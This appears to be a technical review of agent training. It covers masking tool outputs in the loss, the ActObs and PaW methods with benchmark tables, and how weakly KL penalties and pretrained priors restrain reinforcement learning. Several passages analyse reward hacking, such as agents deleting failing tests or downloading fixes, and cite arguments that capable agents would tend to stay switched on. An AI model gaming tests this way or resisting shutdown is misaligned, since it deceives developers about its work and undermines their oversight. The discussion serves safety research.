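In a long transcript, nearly all the other tokens would still have the right value, so the loss curve would look normal. But the model would get no training on the first token of each action. Meng and colleagues found that uncertainty about an action peaks where the action begins, so these first tokens may be among the most important ones.

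Text that a harness writes in the agent's voice can cause another error. When a model in *Search-R1* produces neither a search nor an answer, the program adds a short first-person statement that the action was wrong and the model should rethink. The model didn't write that statement, but a mask based only on the tags around search results would leave it in the loss.

Masking also requires care with the marker that the agent writes to end its turn. Wang and Ammanabrolu attach each turn's reward to this marker. If a mask removes it from the loss during supervised fine-tuning, the model isn't trained to stop and wait for the tool, and it may generate the tool's reply itself.

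Even a correct mask can distort training if the code divides the loss by the wrong number of tokens. Jin and colleagues divide by the number of tokens the model wrote. Suppose the code instead divides each attempt's loss by its total number of tokens, and the model wrote 1,000 tokens in each of two attempts. If the first attempt also contains 1,000 tokens of tool output and the second contains 9,000, each token the model wrote in the first counts five times as much as one in the second. The agent would needlessly learn less from attempts in which it read long files.

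A developer can catch most of these errors by printing the unmasked tokens from a few transcripts and checking that they are exactly what the agent wrote. The check should cover both the loss and the KL penalty, since the code may mask tool outputs in only one of them.

### Fine-tuning on whole transcripts

The argument from cancellation applies to reinforcement learning, where each token's weight depends on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and gives every token in the loss the same positive weight, so including tool outputs always trains the model to predict them better. Developers mask them at this stage mainly because the finished agent will never have to write them.

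*ActObs*, the method in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removes the mask from observations during supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is

L = −(Σ_actions log q + λ · Σ_observations log q) / (|A| + λ|O|)

where q is the model's probability for each token, |A| and |O| are the numbers of action and observation tokens, and λ is the weight on observations. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual action-only training, and ActObs uses 1. The model already processes the observations as context, so the change needs no new data and no extra passes through the model.

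The researchers, from the University of Maryland and Amazon Web Services, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal transcripts that DeepSeek-V3.2 had generated. The transcripts contained 710 million tokens, about 45% of them observations. Both starting checkpoints had already been post-trained. After one pass through the data, every model received the same 135 steps of ordinary GRPO on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with no loss on observations.

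The researchers then tested the models on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each. The table gives pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task, averaged over the tasks.

| Model and stage | Fine-tuned on | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, after fine-tuning | Actions only | 4.5% | 10.4% | 16.9% |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | Actions and observations | 4.4% | 9.9% | 18.0% |
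| 4B, after GRPO | Actions only | 5.6% | 11.1% | 18.0% |
| 4B, after GRPO | Actions and observations | 7.2% | 12.5% | 19.1% |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | Actions only | 9.2% | 18.2% | 24.7% |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | Actions and observations | 7.9% | 16.1% | 22.5% |
| 8B, after GRPO | Actions only | 12.3% | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| 8B, after GRPO | Actions and observations | 11.0% | 19.3% | 27.0% |

At 4B, the two versions were about equal after fine-tuning, and ActObs was ahead at every number of attempts after GRPO. At 8B, ActObs was behind after fine-tuning. After GRPO, it was still 1.3 points behind on a single attempt and led only when the agent had several attempts. A developer whose 8B agent gets one try per task would have done better with the mask.

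The differences are modest for such a small benchmark. At pass@16, one task is worth 1.1 points, so the 4B model's lead comes from a single task and the 8B model's from three. The 4B model's 1.6-point lead on a single attempt is firmer, since each score has a standard error of 0.4. But these standard errors cover only variation between attempts, and repeating the training could change the scores further.

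A test on different tasks gives some extra support. Aider-polyglot is a set of 225 code-editing problems in six programming languages. After GRPO, the 4B ActObs model solved 13.9% of them on a single attempt, compared with 9.7% for the action-only version, although ActObs had been slightly worse before GRPO. At 8B its lead was smaller, 14.2% against 12.7%.

Raising λ, the weight on observations, seems to improve pass@8 but lower pass@1. As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the 8B model's pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while its pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4%, 11.0% and 11.0%.

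### How action-only training harms prediction

The study also measured how masking affects tool-output prediction. On 300 held-out transcripts, the action-only 8B model predicted tool outputs worse than its starting checkpoint across most of each reply, while the ActObs model predicted them better. The ActObs model improved most on a fixed phrase that opens every terminal reply, but it also improved on shell prompts, error lines and other variable text.

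To see how this happened, the researchers saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and computed two gradients on 256 held-out transcripts, one for the action loss and one for the observation loss. They compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity started at 0.83 and fell to the level of noise within the first 10 to 20 of 781 steps. At first, the same update improved both kinds of prediction, probably because the model was still adjusting to the transcripts' general format. After that, training the model to imitate the actions no longer improved its predictions of the observations.

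Perpendicular gradients don't by themselves explain why prediction became worse than at the start. If the directions are exactly perpendicular, a small step on the action loss leaves the observation loss unchanged. But the observation gradient in the action-only model grew to about 41 times the length of the action gradient, because training kept shrinking the action gradient. With plain gradient descent, the change in observation loss for each unit of improvement in action loss is

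−(cosine similarity) × (ratio of lengths)

A similarity of −0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from noise, would then raise the observation loss by 0.41 for every drop of 1 in the action loss. Such small conflicts could add up over hundreds of steps. In the ActObs model, the ratio stayed near 0.5.

This damage seems to come mainly from supervised fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning on actions alone had little effect on the predictions of Shrivastava and colleagues' models. A masked KL penalty doesn't protect a model's predictions of observations under either training method, because it leaves them out.

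### Why would better prediction make a better agent?

The explanation in *Don't Mask the Environment* is that ActObs leaves the policy with more alternatives to explore. After GRPO, the 8B ActObs model had an average entropy of 0.779 on the text it wrote, compared with 0.716 for the action-only model. The two models had similar entropy on the first few tokens of a command, but ActObs had higher entropy later on, where the agent chooses options, file paths and other arguments.

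One task required the agent to start a virtual machine with QEMU. Both agents used the same general approach, but the machine could not start with the default 128 megabytes of memory. A successful ActObs attempt changed one setting at a time and raised the memory to 512 and then 1,024 megabytes, a sequence the action-only agent never tried.

Randomness alone doesn't produce this benefit. Raising the action-only model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched did not help it solve any more tasks. Models trained with ECHO had even higher entropy but did not consistently solve more tasks.

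The researchers also trained versions to test whether the observations have to match the actions. In one 8B version, they paired each action with an observation from another transcript. After fine-tuning, this model solved 3.7% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 7.9% for ActObs, and its pass@4 was 9.0%, compared with 16.1%. It also repeated the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for ActObs. The mismatched observations may have taught it that its commands don't affect the output.

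This control shows that false pairings do harm, but it is weaker evidence on whether true ones help. Another version replaced the observations with production logs unrelated to the actions. It scored 7.9% with one attempt and 16.9% with four, as good as ActObs at the same stage. Neither version went on to GRPO training, where the advantage of ActObs appeared.

A version that did go on to GRPO suggests that timing matters. It was trained for one full pass on observations alone, then one on actions alone. At 8B its final pass@16 was 23.6%, the same as the action-only model's, and at 4B it was slightly worse. If better prediction is what helps, the model may need to keep training on observations until reinforcement learning begins, since later action-only training can erase the improvement in prediction.

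### Noisy tokens and a clipped loss

An obvious worry about training on observations is that much of their loss comes from tokens nobody could predict. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, address this with a loss that gives such tokens little influence. Their method, PaW, adds the prediction of observations to reinforcement learning, as ECHO does, but replaces cross-entropy with

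loss = 1 − p if p ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The part of the gradient that acts on that token's raw score has size 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under the new loss. At a probability of 0.001, cross-entropy applies almost its maximum pressure and the new loss almost none. The cutoff at 0.2 also stops training on any token that the model already predicts fairly well, to discourage it from memorising surface details.

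Lu and colleagues checked which tokens are left out of the loss in WebShop, the simulated online store. Of 1,000 tokens with the lowest probabilities, 81% were noise, mostly product codes, and 0.2% mattered for the task. Of the tokens they examined just above the probability cutoff, 79% were identifiers, numbers or prices.

The new loss considerably changed how many tasks Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved. The table shows the share it solved in WebShop and in the simulated household ALFWorld, averaged over three training runs.

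| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| PaW with the clipped loss | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with cross-entropy | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| PaW with mismatched actions and observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random tokens as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The last two rows are controls that include reinforcement learning, and the ActObs experiments had no such controls. Mismatched observations gave only a small part of the benefit, and random tokens gave essentially none, so the model evidently gained from learning what its own actions do, not just from having more text in the loss.

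On questions that require a search engine, PaW raised GRPO's average score by only about one point, from 43.9% to 44.8% for a 3B model and from 47.9% to 48.8% for a 7B model. This makes sense if search results depend mostly on facts outside the transcript. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 4.0% to 62.2% in WebShop. Under GRPO alone it almost never earned a reward, so it had very little to learn from except WebShop's replies.

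Cross-entropy might have done better in PaW with a much smaller weight, so its poor results there don't prove that it is unsuitable. PaW weights the prediction loss by one minus the ratio of average reward to maximum reward, which gives a weight of about 0.4 when 60% of attempts succeed. ECHO uses cross-entropy successfully with a weight of 0.05. The two methods scale their losses differently, though, so these weights aren't directly comparable.

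The clipped loss could also discard the wrong tokens in a terminal. Applied to the illustrative probabilities for the test summary in the first section, the two losses put this much pressure on each token:

| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy | Clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "3" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| "failed" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A timing digit | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

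The clipped loss nearly stops the timing digits from affecting training, as intended. But it also gives no training on "failed", because the model's probability for that word, 0.50, is above the cutoff. The model could keep predicting test results at even odds indefinitely. A higher cutoff would bring the word back into the loss, but Lu and colleagues found that much higher cutoffs reduced performance in WebShop.

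Lu and colleagues' cutoff suits an environment in which most unpredictable text consists of product codes. In a terminal, an important result is often a choice between two words, and a model can give each a probability well above 0.2 even when it cannot predict which will appear. They leave testing PaW on software engineering for future work. A loss for terminal agents might work better if it identified noise by position, for example by masking timings and process numbers while keeping ordinary cross-entropy on words that report a result.

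## How far can a base model's distribution restrain an agent in training?

A pretrained distribution restrains an agent only weakly once the agent has found a behaviour that clearly earns more reward. With a KL penalty of weight 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.014 is enough to overcome odds of a million to one against a behaviour. Several recent recipes for training agents have no KL penalty, so only the starting point and the limits of exploration restrain the agent. Developers who keep a penalty often measure it against a fine-tuned model instead of the base model.

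### Retargetability

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for repairing code and gets an agent that repairs code. If a different reward would have produced an agent that edits the tests instead, the training process is retargetable between those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes and θ a setting of the reward function. The process is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement φ of the rewards reverses the result whenever A was more likely:

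P(A | θ) > P(B | θ) implies P(A | φ·θ) < P(B | φ·θ)

Here φ might swap the reward for repairing a parser with the reward for editing a test file. The definition describes the training process, so a process can be retargetable even if the finished agent's goals are hard to change. A process that produced the same agent under every reward would not be retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n suitable rearrangements exist, then at least n times as many reward settings favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one outcome and escaping leaves several open, so most settings favour escape. They argue that, for the same reason, sufficiently capable agents would tend to stay switched on. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses simplifying assumptions to prove a related result for agents that can choose to shut down in a new situation.

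Developers don't pick rewards at random, so a count of reward settings doesn't give the probability that a real agent will seek power. The strength of the pretrained prior matters because the theorems require a retargetable process, and they would no longer apply if pretraining made the result insensitive to the reward.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The simplest case is a single decision. The reference model gives action a the probability π₀(a), the action earns an average reward r(a), and the penalty has weight β. Training maximises

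J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a))

with the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) equals the same constant c:

r(a) − β · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β = c

Solving for π(a) gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z cancels when we compare two actions:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

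An unlikely action therefore draws level with a likely one when its extra reward equals β times the log of the odds against it.

| Odds against the action in the reference | Extra reward needed | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 (0.9 against 0.1) | 2.2β | 0.11 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.9β | 0.35 | 0.0069 |
| 1 million to 1 | 13.8β | 0.69 | 0.014 |

If a successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns 0, an action's extra reward is the amount it adds to the chance of success. A penalty of 0.05 then restrains the agent substantially, because a one-in-a-million action would have to raise the success rate by 69 percentage points to become as likely as not. With a penalty of 0.001, an increase of 1.4 points is enough, and an increase of 5 points makes the action almost certain.

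GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. When half the attempts succeed, this doubles the gap between success and failure, so a β of 0.05 acts roughly like 0.025. When 1% succeed, it multiplies the gap by about ten, and the same β acts roughly like 0.005.

An agent makes many decisions in a row, but the formula still holds at each one if we replace r(a) with the reward the agent can expect after the action, minus the penalties it will incur on later decisions.

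### The case for the prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the sequences with the highest reward. They point out that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured exactly what people want. The penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety.

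The prior has the most effect where the reward can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that in code generation, a clean solution and a brittle hack that passes the tests can earn the same reward. Equal rewards cancel in the formula, so if the reference gives 97% to the clean solution and 3% to the hack, the optimum does too, however small β is. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general result that outputs with equal reward keep their reference proportions as β approaches zero.

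This protection is fragile, however, because it depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the clean solution passes the tests 80% of the time and the hack always passes. The hack's share at the optimum rises from 3% to 8% if β is 0.2, to 63% if β is 0.05, and to almost 100% if β is 0.001. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same dependence in Bayesian terms: a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, and a very weak one corresponds to taking the reward as absolute truth.

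Others expect the prior to matter because training changes a model gradually. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* reviews training methods since 1992 and finds a trend towards limiting how far each update shifts the probabilities of actions. It argues that a model trained this way is unlikely to adopt a bizarre strategy with a high reward unless similar strategies have already worked. Another post, *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, calls pretraining a buffer against power-seeking. It reasons that pretraining comes first and seems to teach more strongly than reinforcement learning, and that a helpful character rarely gets in the way of solving a task. But it expects training on long tasks to wear the buffer down, and the result in a given situation to depend partly on how familiar each kind of training has made that situation. Both arguments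 are plausible, but neither post measures the size of the effect.

### Unfamiliar situations

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that a reference trained by imitation gives the least protection in new situations. A KL penalty for departing from a trusted person's behaviour would be safe, because it is infinite for any action that person would never take. A model trained to imitate the person can't rule those actions out completely. Suppose the programmers in its training data never delete a failing test. If the model gives deletion a 1% chance, its pretraining loss is only about 0.01 nats higher per decision. An agent that copies the model exactly gets no penalty, yet it deletes one failing test in a hundred.

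Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis, with more weight on those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will go on acting as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some new event and then start maximising a particular reward. Both make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data can't separate them. If the second hypothesis takes Δ more bits to describe, its weight is lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ. If an agent follows it after the event, the agent's KL divergence from the predictor is at most about Δ · ln 2 nats over the rest of its run.

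An extra 20 bits would add 13.9 nats, about as much as one action with odds of a million to one. A program that maximises a reward would take far more than 20 bits to describe, but with β at 0.001, even 1,000 bits would reduce the reward by only 0.69. More training data helps only by making the simplest new events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Agents constantly encounter new events, such as the error codes of a company's internal service.

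The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Real networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors, and they may extend "programmers don't delete failing tests" to new situations better than the proof assumes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure.

To test part of the argument, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral-8x7B's base model as both the student and the reference. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 per reply. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model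 predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably.

A judge model chose the base model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons. This is good evidence that an agent can, with little KL divergence, push a base model into a simple pattern that few real teachers would follow. The test used an ordinary conversation, though, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations.

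Cohen and colleagues used a budget because they couldn't find a fixed β that worked. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped it from learning anything. This difficulty follows from the formula, because the β that blocks a bad strategy with a high reward also blocks good strategies with lower rewards.

One proposed alternative is a more cautious reference, which would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the trusted person. The remaining probability would go to asking for help. In theory, a penalty for departing from this reference would be at least as strict as one for departing from the person's own behavior. No one knows how to compute this reference for a large model.

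How well a KL penalty works also depends on how often the reward is wrong by a large amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can work well when large errors are very rare. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. A reward that is always 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, but a flawed test can still reward the wrong behaviour.

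### Why a low KL per token can mislead

A commenter on the post about KL divergence accepts that the penalty keeps a model's text natural but doubts that it restrains long-term plans, since the model might write several fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. The arithmetic supports this worry, because twenty choices that each have a probability of one half under the reference model have a combined probability of about one in a million. An agent can therefore arrive at a very unlikely plan without writing any surprising sentences.

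The opposite case is just as hard to see in an average. If an agent always takes one action that the reference gave a one-in-a-million chance, that action adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. Averaged over 10,000 action tokens, that is 0.0014 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total divergence. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the agents with a 20-nat budget were silent in a larger share of their turns, even though the KL per token was lower.

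No published work seems to compare KL per token in agent transcripts and ordinary conversation. *Don't Mask the Environment* comes closest. It uses the action tokens of 200 shared terminal transcripts to compare agents before and after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make the same measurement on chat. It also measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one, the reverse of the usual penalty. On general text, Kishino and colleagues found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between a model before and after fine-tuning, or about 1.1 nats for a four-byte token.

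A useful comparison would score the same two checkpoints on both kinds of text and report separate figures for reasoning and commands, plus a total for each decision.

### Which recipes still use a penalty?

Early work on training language models from human preferences set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted the penalty's weight, β, to stay near it. The benefit of the penalty was still uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models against an imperfect reward and scored them with a better one. The score from the better reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

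Many agent developers have since dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the GLM-5 recipe removes it to speed up learning, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. Lambert also helped develop the terminal agents in *Tmax* (2026), which have up to 27 billion parameters. There, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. *Tool-Star* also set the penalty's weight to zero, and Shrivastava and colleagues trained without a penalty except where they note otherwise.

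Lambert attributes the change to a different source of instability. With long tasks, the model that wrote an attempt can differ noticeably from the model being updated. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, describes asynchronous training, in which attempts and updates run at the same time. For the Tmax agents, training grew more unstable once attempts passed 10 turns, and no instability appeared below five. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models. This limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still make an agent very different from the starting model.

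KL penalties are still used in training agents. *TRACE* (2026) describes an objective with a KL term as common for agents, and *BRIDGE* (2026) includes the term to prevent over-optimisation of the reward. In a related field, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that even a β of 0.0001 prevented this. With a β that small, a reward advantage of 0.0014 is enough at the optimum to offset a million-to-one preference in the reference model. The penalty could therefore hardly preserve the reference model's choices, so it probably helps by steadying the updates.

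The reference is normally the model from which reinforcement learning starts, and for agents that model has often had earlier post-training. Wang and Ammanabrolu, for instance, start from models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For any action,

log(π/π_base) = log(π/π_start) + log(π_start/π_base)

A penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint limits only the first term. If fine-tuning has already raised an action's probability from one in a million to one in two, the agent can keep taking it half the time without penalty. Such a penalty would keep the agent close to the base model's distribution only in runs that start from a true base model, like some of those by Jin and colleagues and Xue and colleagues.

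### Exploration without a penalty

With β at zero, the base model can still matter because an agent learns only from actions it tries. Shrivastava and colleagues ran 500 training steps with 16 attempts per task and a batch size of 16. If the batch size counts tasks, that makes 128,000 attempts. When each attempt reaches a given decision once, an action of probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^128,000:

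| Probability of the action | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.8 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.28 | 72% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.128 | 12% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0128 | 1.3% |

If an action could occur at any of 16 turns, there are 16 times as many attempts, and the chance of it appearing at least once rises from 12% to 87%. Shrivastava and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which lowers the chance by making rare tokens rarer. If nearly all the remaining probability is on one other token, a one-in-a-million token falls to about one in 32 million, and its chance of appearing in 128,000 attempts falls from 12% to 0.4%.

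Sampling the action once changes little, because even if GRPO reinforces it, the action is still rare after one small update. Training can reach it sooner by building up to it gradually. For example, an agent rewarded for loosening a test's expected value may become more likely to skip the test, and later to delete it. The calculation therefore applies to a direct jump from the starting distribution and underestimates what a long run can reach in small steps.

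Many unwanted actions aren't that rare even before training, so reinforcement learning would quickly find a shortcut like downloading the finished fix, one of the cheats that *No Second Run* had to filter out.

Turner and Tadepalli make exploration part of their account of retargetability. DQN, an older game-playing algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards in other rooms can't change what it learns. Swapping the rewards for a key and a sword can redirect an algorithm that explores several rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) relaxes the restraint by changing the KL penalty to encourage exploration on "critical tokens", which strongly affect the final result. This made training more efficient for a small model on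 an arithmetic task, but an agent's critical tokens could also be the ones where a restraint matters most.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that models learning from their own attempts tend towards solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model. Lambert also shows a run that started from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with no penalty (β = 0). Over about a million attempts, the reward rose while the KL divergence first increased and then fluctuated. This tendency favours the nearest of several high-reward solutions, so it offers no protection when the nearest one is a cheat.

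### Predicting a tool's output is different from choosing an action

A model that predicts tool outputs well doesn't necessarily have a strong prior over actions, because predicting outputs and choosing actions are separate abilities. It might predict exactly what pytest will print after someone deletes the failing test, but the probability it gives to the deletion itself could be high or low. Accurate prediction could even make cheating easier, because the model can predict that the summary will show only passing tests after the deletion.

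In a direct test, *Don't Mask the Environment* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tool outputs alone. The model then solved none of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 in four attempts at each, while the starting checkpoint had succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts. Format may explain part of the failure, since the model had no practice in writing commands. A model trained on actions first and then on outputs alone also scored zero.

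The same study measured the margin between the most likely and second most likely tokens in a command. The average margin was 7.00 after fine-tuning on actions alone and 6.56 after fine-tuning on actions and outputs. If these are differences in natural log-probability, the typical odds were about 1,100 to 1 and 700 to 1. The model that predicted outputs better had a slightly weaker prior over commands. Fine-tuning with outputs from unrelated transcripts lowered the margin almost as much, to 6.59, so better output prediction probably wasn't the cause. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.007 would offset even the larger margin.

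A strong prior can also steer an agent towards poor actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's average action at 60% of the best possible performance and steadily narrowed its distribution. The KL terms and gradients grew enormously, training became unstable, and the agent's returns fell or improved less. The equivalent for a language model would be a reference that gives 98% probability to a poor command, so that shifting to any better command incurs a large KL penalty. A KL penalty towards a model mid-trained on agent transcripts would also help preserve the bad habits of the agents that wrote them.
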